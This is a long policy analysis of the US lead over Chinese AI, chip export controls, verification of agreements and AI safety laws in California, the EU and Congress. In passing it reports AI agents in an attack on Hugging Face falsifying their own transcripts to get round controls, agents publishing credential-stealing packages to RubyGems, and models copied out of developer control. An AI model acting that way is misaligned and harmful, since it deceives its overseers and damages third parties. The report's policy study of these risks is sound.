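Most recent estimates put Chinese models six to nine months behind American ones. The research organisation Epoch AI finds that they have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months, based on how long ago American models reached the current scores of China's best models on dozens of tests. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, estimated the gap in October at about six months (The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026)). In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a speaker apparently from Anthropic puts it at six to nine months.

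Some estimates are lower. *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an April opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, put the gap between the United States and China at two to three months. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in December 2025, put open-weight models about four to eight months behind the best closed ones, and Mozilla's September estimate of the same gap was just over four months. These two figures don't directly compare China with the United States. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but some Chinese models are closed.

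Epoch dates each model by its public release. ChinaTalk estimates that this understates the American lead by about two months, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. That would make the true gap about nine months.

The table compares the proposed delays with leads of four, seven and nine months. It uses the worst case for the United States, in which American work stops during each delay and Chinese work continues at full speed.

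| American delay | Share of a 4-month lead | Share of a 7-month lead | Share of a 9-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks, once | 35% | 20% | 15% |
| 60 days, once | 49% | 28% | 22% |
| 90 days, once | 74% | 42% | 33% |
| 60 days before each of three generations | 148% | 85% | 66% |
| 90 days before each of three generations | 222% | 127% | 99% |

A single delay leaves the United States ahead in every case. Repeated delays could use up the whole lead, though each would use up half as much if American staff worked at half speed during it.

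The table also leaves out the effect of American progress on Chinese progress. Chinese developers train models on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. They also adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work, and buy training data after it becomes cheap. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding behind the leader. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would lose some of this benefit.

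According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which, based on past trends, should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. IFP thinks distillation shortens that lead by about six and a half months. The evidence is scarce, but the speaker at Stanford similarly claimed that the lead would be closer to 18 months without distillation.

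IFP's figures also give a rough estimate of how much a limit on computing power would shorten the American lead. A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. American developers could give up half their computing power and still be about three months ahead, even if China gained as much from distillation as before. If they gave up three-quarters, their lead would be roughly zero. This assumes that each doubling adds the same amount of time, which is a simplification.

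Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic despite starting from a smaller American advantage in computing power, about nine to one for the two countries as a whole. He estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast once the two have equally good models. A company that had used part of its lead to work on safety could then keep pace with China using only a fraction of its computers. He also points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might lose less time than it seems to. His case would be weaker if China pooled its computing power in one project and American companies couldn't, a possibility he takes seriously.

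The effect of a slowdown on the American lead depends on the kind of delay as well as its length. If American companies hold back finished models for longer before release, Chinese developers have to wait longer to learn from them, so the true gap may stay the same or even grow. Amodei's waiting period would not delay release. For two or three months, a company couldn't use its new model to develop the next one, but Chinese rivals could already be learning from it. On this reasoning, a waiting period would reduce the lead more than a release delay of the same length.

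A country can lead by months on test scores without having a military or economic lead. Bauschard asks which capabilities count and whether an advantage would survive the next release. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* predicts that China will do best at applying AI, for example in manufacturing, where it could win with slightly worse models. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, cites figures showing that some Chinese models can handle about 75% of the engineering tasks on one measurement platform at about a fifth of the American cost. Faster frontier training in America would do little to counter competition on applications and price.

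No one has settled how large a lead the US would need before slowing down. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she put this question to people in Washington who wanted to get further ahead first, and none had a clear answer. She thinks anxiety about China, more than any measurement, keeps moving the target. If she is right, the argument for getting ahead first would justify postponing a slowdown indefinitely.

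### Whether export controls can protect it

Amodei wants to widen the lead over China and then use some of it for safety. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* reports that he believes tighter restrictions would widen it significantly "over the next 3-5 years". Anthropic thinks closing gaps in chip controls and cracking down on distillation could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*.

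Amodei and OpenAI both back three bills that would close some of these gaps:

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell, and restrict Chinese developers' remote use of advanced chips in other countries |
| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad |
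| MATCH Act | Press allies to adopt American limits on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment, then impose the limits on their companies if they refuse |

Congress is close to passing all three as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites people familiar with the talks who said that Senator Tim Scott agreed to their inclusion on 3 December, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed. Both chambers still have to pass the final text, but they probably will, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported on 11 November that the White House had suggested wording for the bills but had not endorsed them.

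Eastland says the OVERWATCH ban would last at least 18 months, whereas Lau and colleagues describe the revised text as a permanent ban. An 18-month ban might expire during a longer slowdown. The Commerce Department has already begun to restrict remote access with its 16 November interim rule on overseas data centres.

Of the three, the MATCH Act probably matters most over the long term. In 2024 and 2025, China imported about 90 immersion lithography machines a year, which print the circuits on chips and which China has great difficulty making itself. ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* reports an estimate that at this rate China could approach or reach parity with the United States in making AI chips within a decade. Foreign toolmakers, such as the Dutch company ASML, use American technology, and the bill relies on this as a legal basis for restricting their sales too. In the version described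 in ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, allies would have 150 days to act first.

Some experts think China's most advanced chipmaking machines would stop working within a year without foreign maintenance. But ASML's engineers in China are mostly Chinese and could work for the factories directly, and local suppliers could replace some of the parts. Negotiators have also softened this part of the bill, so toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines rather than face an outright ban. Cutting China off also gives Chinese toolmakers a guaranteed market.

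Nvidia and other companies had objected that chip tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. Nvidia's objection is weaker now that the company requires some foreign customers to use its own tracking software. A commentator in *The Jensen Huang Panic* (Hindustan Times) defends the old policy on overseas data centres as a deliberate trade-off that drew Chinese customers away from Chinese chips and gave the United States a chance to monitor those customers.

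China could also retaliate by withholding rare earths that American manufacturers need for missiles and drones. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes the fear of losing them as the main constraint on tougher measures. Bauschard raises a worse possibility, that Chinese leaders who expected a permanent American advantage might act against Taiwan before it was too late. Nobody can reliably estimate how likely this is, but it counts against the assumption that a larger American lead is always safer.

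Evidence on whether past chip controls worked is mixed. According to The Cipher Brief, they are losing their effect, since the gap has narrowed despite them. But Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) reports that in January 2026 leaders from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu gave China only a slim chance of catching up and cited the controls. They may have said this to persuade Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's H200s.

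None of the three bills targets distillation, which IFP estimates halves the United States' natural lead. The companies have tried to limit it themselves by hiding their models' full reasoning and blocking suspicious accounts. ChinaTalk reports Anthropic's claim that these measures have cut the data harvested by 90 to 99%, but Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them. Chinese developers can also still see the code that American models write, and can test whether it works.

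### What China has said and done

Chinese officials and state media dismissed Amodei's first essay on pacing. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" but did not directly address the proposal to slow down, according to Forbes BiH's *Kina odbacuje pozive na usporavanje razvoja AI-ja*. The state newspaper China Daily wrote that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global". The hostility is easy to understand, since Amodei was asking China to cooperate while also asking Washington to cut off China's supply of chips.

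On 14 September, the same day as that editorial, China released an updated AI safety framework, which warns that AI is showing a tendency towards recursive self-improvement. It says that the possibility that AI's speed and direction could exceed human control "demands attention and vigilance", according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, thinks Amodei and the Chinese government agree on more than people assume (Haber.ba's *Nova velika bitka SAD-a i Kine*).

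Senior Chinese experts made a similar argument at a forum in Hong Kong in early December, after Amodei's and Altman's November essays. The Free Press Journal, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said "Development is paramount". He did not want regulators to hold back progress over any single worry, but he would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said that evidence and the market should determine the pace of development, not powerful people with vested interests. He also wanted compulsory incident reports and compared AI to aviation, as Amodei had done in June.

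Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, the moderator, was more cautious and warned that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that he also thinks self-improvement has already begun.

These men advise the government but do not speak for it. Together, their remarks suggest that China would reject a general slowdown but might discuss limits aimed at particular dangers.

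Current Chinese law does not limit the pace of AI development. China has separate rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, and the government said in May that it was speeding up work on a comprehensive law. The generative AI rules, in force since 2023, require a security assessment before some services reach the public. Officials can use this requirement to delay a release, but it does not cover what a company does with a model internally.

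After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI risks and a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents. Axios reported at the time that the next exchange was due by November. But Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng do not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI at that month's Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, and the status of both arrangements is unclear. Gong said the two sides still needed to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents they must report.

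An incident channel might make China less inclined to race, without slowing anyone down. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a mathematical model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of a race between two countries. In one of its four outcomes, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake. In the model, this ends when the follower comes to see a catastrophe as more damaging, not when its chip supply is cut. Detailed reports of incidents like the Hugging Face attack could change China's view in this way, if Chinese officials believed them.

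### Checking compliance

According to Kumari, Amodei thinks an agreement with China would need either strong verification or terms so limited that cheating could not bring a decisive military advantage. Terms are easiest to verify when they cover things inspectors can count or detect from a distance. The New Indian Express notes that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which other countries could not detect. Amodei's model for a limit on self-improvement is SALT, the American–Soviet talks that capped missiles. Each side could count the other's missiles by satellite, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions.

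Inspectors would need evidence from the chips. Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a full account of the training run. Inspectors would then repeat small parts of the run to check that the account was true. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build a secret stock.

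Even small gaps in such a system could allow a large secret training run. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 50,000 H100s can perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, in about 58 days. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about a million H100 equivalents at home and almost another million rented abroad. If inspectors missed 5% of the chips at home, China would have enough for a secret run of this size, assuming it could connect them to work together.

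Governments don't yet have the equipment for this sort of inspection. In August IFP recommended that the government and industry build test facilities and a fully verifiable data centre, that intelligence agencies develop their own ways of monitoring foreign computing power, and that officials use the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

A waiting period would be harder to verify than a limit on computing power. Inspectors would have to know which model Chinese staff had used for each piece of research, and in America that is the job of embedded evaluators. Neither government is likely to let the other's evaluators work inside its leading companies. Limits based on capability face Xue's problem, because an inspector can't confirm that a model is below a threshold if the developer doesn't know whether it is.

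### Short delays, long delays and bans

The argument about China is a weak objection to a short delay. Anthropic's six weeks takes at most about a fifth off a seven-month lead, and a single 90-day wait takes off about two-fifths. The 90-day wait would endanger the lead only under the lowest estimate, which puts the lead at two to three months. The remaining worry is that one delay leads to another.

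The argument is much stronger against a slowdown that lasts a year or more. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two to work on alignment, longer than almost every estimate of the present lead. American companies could not safely slow down for that long on their own unless the lead first grew to the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic thinks possible, or China slowed down too. Chinese developers would slow down somewhat because they would have less to copy. But the controls that might widen the lead could take years to have their full effect, and Amodei wants to slow down now.

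The argument that a slowdown would give China the lead applies almost fully to an American ban with no end date. Chinese developers would probably reach the frozen American level within about a year and could then continue, though more slowly without a leader to follow. Export controls could delay this but not prevent it. A ban would therefore have to include China, as the draft international agreement would. It would also need more reliable verification than any other kind of slowdown, because a country that cheated would be the only one still advancing.

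## What binding rules require, and what they can and cannot fix

A reliable agreement with China is probably years away, but some binding rules already apply to the leading developers. The European Union's rules took effect in August 2025 and California's in January 2026. Most such rules require companies to publish or report information. None now in force limits how much or how fast companies may train models.

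### What the laws require

California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who raise serious concerns. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally.

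SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident leaves out much of what alarmed people in 2026. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. A stolen model or a loss of control counts only if someone dies or is injured, and a third category starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face fits none of these. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls. The attack might fit it, because some of the agents falsified their own transcripts, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, as judged by the developer. Public data also doesn't show whether the model mainly responsible took more than 10^26 operations to train. If it didn't, SB 53 required no report on it.

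The EU AI Act applies from a lower threshold, 10^25 operations, and requires more. The provider of such a model must test it, reduce severe risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The definition of a serious incident is also a problem here. Legislators wrote it for finished AI products and later reused it for general-purpose models. It covers serious harm to property, which LawAI takes to mean physical objects, so a purely digital break-in might not count. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they do not bind courts. The Act may also not cover a model that a company uses only internally and never puts on the EU market.

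OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but not an incident in May when its agents flooded RubyGems, a library of shared software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI suspects that legal uncertainty partly explains the difference.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 resemble California's law, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). OpenAI has treated all three as one emerging consensus. The table compares the European law with the two American laws whose terms have received the most attention.

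| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Large developers, on terms close to California's | Providers of models on the EU market; strictest duties above 10^25 operations |
| Main duties | Safety framework, incident reports, risk summaries, whistleblower protection | Safety framework and incident reports | Testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports |
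| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Power to block a model | None | None | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model within the EU |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

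A $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of revenue for a company that earns $65 billion a year, while a fine of 3% of its turnover would be $1.95 billion.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, says that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. That seems right for the American laws, which let a company comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. If the claim is meant to include Europe, it is too broad, because providers there have to reduce the risks they find.

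### California's next step

Newsom signed two more laws in September 2026. SB 813 lets the state certify independent organisations that assess models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Neither law seems to require developers to hire an assessor or auditor, since Newsom asked experts in an executive order later that month whether the law should. Both will take time to have any effect. The state has until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for certifying organisations and until 1 December 2027 to complete the main work on the register, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

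The order also asked for advice on a "kill switch", a tested way to shut a model down in an emergency. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required one, along with outside audits. In November his officials, advised by four experts, recommended going further than that bill. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) and CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describe the main proposals:

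- The state sets minimum safety standards for training, development and release.
- Licensed verifiers test models against those standards, and the state may assign them instead of letting companies choose.
- Developers report critical incidents within 48 hours and disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.
- The state can cap the use of AI to build more capable AI.
- Officials can order an immediate shutdown if a developer does not contain a dangerous model.

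The cap would go beyond any rule now in force because it would limit how a company develops its models. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials could use the shutdown power only with compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that works and lift it once the danger passed. But a shutdown order works only on a model that the developer still controls, not on downloaded parameters or a copy that agents have moved to someone else's computers.

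None of these recommendations is law yet. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom has drafted bills and wants legislators to pass them within 30 days, before he leaves office. Legislators can introduce new bills when they return on 7 December.

### Federal testing without a federal law

The US federal government requires much less. In early June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that directed officials to develop a framework with frontier developers, according to Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026). The framework includes a way for the government to review models before release, but participation is voluntary.

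ARI claims in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* gives two examples from June: the restriction on Anthropic's Mythos-class models and a request that OpenAI temporarily hold back GPT-5.6.

The administration has intervened at least twice without publishing criteria, and could do so again. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's order against it came without specifics. The other case, involving OpenAI, was a request rather than an order. Two cases in one month don't amount to a regular practice, and neither intervention lasted long. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, and both developers have released newer models since.

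The main federal testing body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. It began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration has renamed it twice. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent head. If each specialist costs $500,000 a year in pay and overheads, CAISSI's budget would pay for 20 people to examine about five frontier developers. Anthropic alone is moving several times that many technical staff to safety and security work.

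Several reports suggest that the centre has also lost independence. In June Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments. In April the White House had asked its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of his appointment. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, reported in October that three senior staff would move to the White House. A month later, two former officials told AP that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

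These accounts come from unnamed people, but they are consistent with each other. A White House official confirmed the planned move to The Information and blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. CAISI's senior staff therefore probably answer to the White House to some extent. Nobody has shown that political officials changed a test result, but outsiders could hardly tell, because the centre now publishes nothing. Some people quoted by AP think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

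The FTC has opened an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot have prompted it. The FTC has no AI safety statute to enforce, but it can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice if the promise would have influenced customers. This gives safety pledges some legal force, although a first case usually ends in an order to stop the practice, without a fine.

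### Competing drafts of a federal law

Developers, campaigners and the White House have all told Congress what a federal law should contain. The White House (2026) sent its framework in March. OpenAI published a blueprint in June, and Google has published one too. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation, examines OpenAI's blueprint provision by provision. The table compares four of the proposals.

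| | White House, March | OpenAI, June | Anthropic, November | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets standards | Industry and existing agencies; no new rule-making body | The federal testing centre, working with developers | Government | A federal regulator |
| Power to block a model | Not proposed | No; the centre only recommends | Yes, including training | Yes, including training |
| State laws | No state regulation of AI development | No state laws on the same frontier risks | States may be stricter in most areas | States may be stricter |
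| Liability | States may not penalise developers for other people's crimes | No blanket protection for severe harms | Existing law stays | Compliance gives no protection |

OpenAI would require the centre to evaluate the most capable models before release. The developer would then decide what to do about the findings and publish its response. If the centre missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that this makes the rule weakest when the centre is busiest.

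The queue described earlier shows roughly how often that might happen. If an agency can finish an average of 12 examinations a year, the probability that it takes longer than t years over a given model is e^(−(12 − a)t), where a is the number of models that developers submit each year. With a two-month deadline, the agency would be late on about 37% of models if developers submitted 6 a year, 61% if they submitted 9, and 85% if they submitted 11. This assumes the agency finishes each examination even after the model's release. Khan suggests replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension, which would give the agency a second chance but delay the developer.

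ARI's plan would cover only companies that have started training a model using at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A regulator would update the standards at fixed intervals but could never lower the margin of safety. Government examiners would do all the checking at first, because few private auditors have the skill, and might later share some of it with accredited firms. Companies would report on how far they had automated their research every quarter and within four business days of any major change. The law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

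ARI and California's advisers differ on who should have to go to court after an emergency order. Under ARI's plan, the order lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a judge to extend it. Under the California plan, it stays in force until the developer wins a challenge or the danger passes. ARI's plan protects better against political abuse, but the California plan is safer if the danger is real and the government's lawyers are slow to request an extension.

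### Preemption and liability

Preemption, the displacement of state laws by federal law, is the main obstacle to a deal in Congress. A president cannot preempt state laws by himself, so Trump's order of December 2025 cancelled none, though it threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of some federal broadband money. In July the FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that laws like Colorado's AI Act give way where they conflict with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Courts have not yet settled the question. Colorado replaced its law in May, before a judge had ruled on challenges by xAI and the Justice Department.

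Congress has not wanted a simple ban on state rules either. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. A House draft of June 2026 proposed preempting state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That draft led to the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, which would bar states from adding duties for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States could still regulate businesses that use AI and pass laws to protect children. Trahan's planned rewrite would spare stricter state laws on disclosure, audits and incident reports.

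Industry wants one set of national rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, warns that inconsistent state laws burden small businesses most, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied at the same event that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The association estimates that preempting state laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, but *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that this figure depends on the association's own assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI.

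The argument about cost is fairly weak for frontier safety, because the state laws on it resemble one another and apply mainly to a handful of very large companies. The argument is stronger for a start-up that sells a chatbot in every state and faces different rules on age checks and privacy.

Khan warns that Congress could cancel state laws on the day it passes a bill, while the federal tests meant to replace them might take years to develop. A bill could avoid this gap by leaving each state law in force until the matching federal rule is ready.

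There is less agreement on liability than the drafts suggest. OpenAI's blueprint opposes blanket protection for developers, but Khan calls this a stance rather than a standard, because it doesn't explain how careful a company has to be or who may sue. Trahan's discussion draft, the CLAIM Act, goes further. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, it would let people sue a developer when its AI causes harm by doing something that would be illegal for a person to do. That would cover a swarm of agents that breaks into another company's computers. For now, prosecutors have to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, whose rules about intent are better suited to human hackers. LawAI thinks prosecutors have an arguable case but wants Congress to cover developers whose recklessness lets agents break in.

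### What the November midterms changed

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate when the new Congress meets in January, Lau and colleagues report. Those majorities let the party run committees, demand documents and decide what reaches a vote, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Overriding a Trump veto would take about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted.

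In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) thinks strong AI legislation is now much more likely, although he does not believe AI decided the election. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that Amodei's ideas still went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. Since then, Senator Maria Cantwell, who will probably chair the committee in charge of such bills, has called for enforceable federal safety standards, independent audits before release and compulsory incident reports. Some Republicans might support parts of this. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* mentions Senator Josh Hawley, who has introduced a bill on developers' liability.

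A safety rule could also pass as part of a bill that Trump needs, such as the annual defence act. The chip controls may pass that way this month. Congress can also use its control of spending. The House's June draft implied about $100 million a year for the testing centre, ten times its present budget.

The voluntary framework and the Justice Department's campaign against state laws both continue, because the election did not cancel any executive order. The election also makes broad preemption less likely, because most Democratic proposals treat federal rules as a minimum. The states may therefore matter more than Congress for the next two years. Democrats now hold 30 governorships and took full control of six more state governments.

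### One company and a 60-day wait

A single case best shows how much a statute adds. Suppose a company has just trained a much more capable model, and a rule requires it to wait 60 days before using that model to develop the next one. After 20 days a rival releases something impressive, and the managers want to start at once, which would gain them 40 days.

If the wait is a voluntary pledge, the managers can change it. An embedded evaluator might object in public, and some employees might leave. If the company kept advertising the pledge after breaking it, the FTC could investigate, but the company can avoid that by announcing the change first. Its rivals never made the pledge, so the company could lose some of its lead by waiting out the last 40 days.

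Under an audited standard, the managers can't rewrite the rule by themselves. They would probably argue that the new model is not significantly more capable, or that the work counts as safety research. An auditor with access to the company's records could reject both claims, though an annual audit might come months too late. The result then depends on who reads the report, which goes to the company's own board under the White House accord. California's advisers would give the state an unredacted copy. The auditor may also hesitate to reject the company's claims. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

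Under a statute, the company would make the same two arguments, but an agency or a court would rule on them. The agency could demand records, fine the company and order it to stop, and the law could protect an employee who reported the breach. All its American rivals would have to wait too, so a company that obeyed would lose little ground to them. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, the legal penalty would make waiting the better choice.

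To deter a company, the expected penalty has to exceed what the company would gain by breaking the rule. A company with annual turnover of $65 billion takes in about $7.1 billion in 40 days. If the head start from skipping the wait were worth 5% of that, the company would gain about $360 million. A fine of $1 million, California's present maximum, would not deter it even if the regulator always found out, and neither would $1 million for each of the 40 days. A fine of 3% of turnover, or $1.95 billion, would deter it if the chance of getting caught were above about 18%. The 5% is a guess, but the gain would have to be tiny for California's maximum to be a deterrent.

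A regulator could instead add the 40 skipped days to the company's next wait. That would take back the time without requiring an estimate of its value, but the company would keep whatever its staff had learned.

### Where a statute can fail

A law can become outdated before it is put into practice. In 2022 Congress required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents. Khan notes that by June 2026 officials had still not settled which incidents count. If developers need 120 days for each generation of models, those four years would cover about twelve generations. LawAI proposes letting California's emergency agency add new kinds of reportable incident by regulation. This would be faster than passing a new statute, but it would give the companies with the most expertise many chances to influence the agency.

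Political pressure on the tester may be harder to prevent than delays. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department shows how a government can use a technical power against a company it disagrees with. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In March the department labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered its products removed from the department's systems. A federal judge in California found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. A divided appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under a different statute, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

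An official who could also block models would have more power to misuse. Published criteria, written reasons and quick court review would limit the danger. So would a testing body whose head the president could not easily dismiss, though the courts have recently made such independence harder to secure. Having no statute does not protect developers, because the administration acted against Anthropic twice in 2026 using laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

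American law has little force over a developer that works and sells elsewhere. The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, so it could cover a Chinese developer with European customers. Its fines depend on worldwide turnover. But the Act doesn't impose a waiting period, which would be hard to verify abroad anyway.

Legislatures cannot supply tests that scientists have not invented. Khan points out that OpenAI's blueprint makes recursive self-improvement and loss of control central, yet nobody has an agreed way to measure either. Until researchers develop such measures, a law will work best if it depends on things an inspector can count or observe, such as the days since training ended, the share of computing power a company gives to automated research, and whether an agent has broken out of its test environment. A rule that stops a model when its risk becomes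 "unacceptable" covers more of what people fear, but an agency that used it today would have to defend a judgement about which experts disagree.
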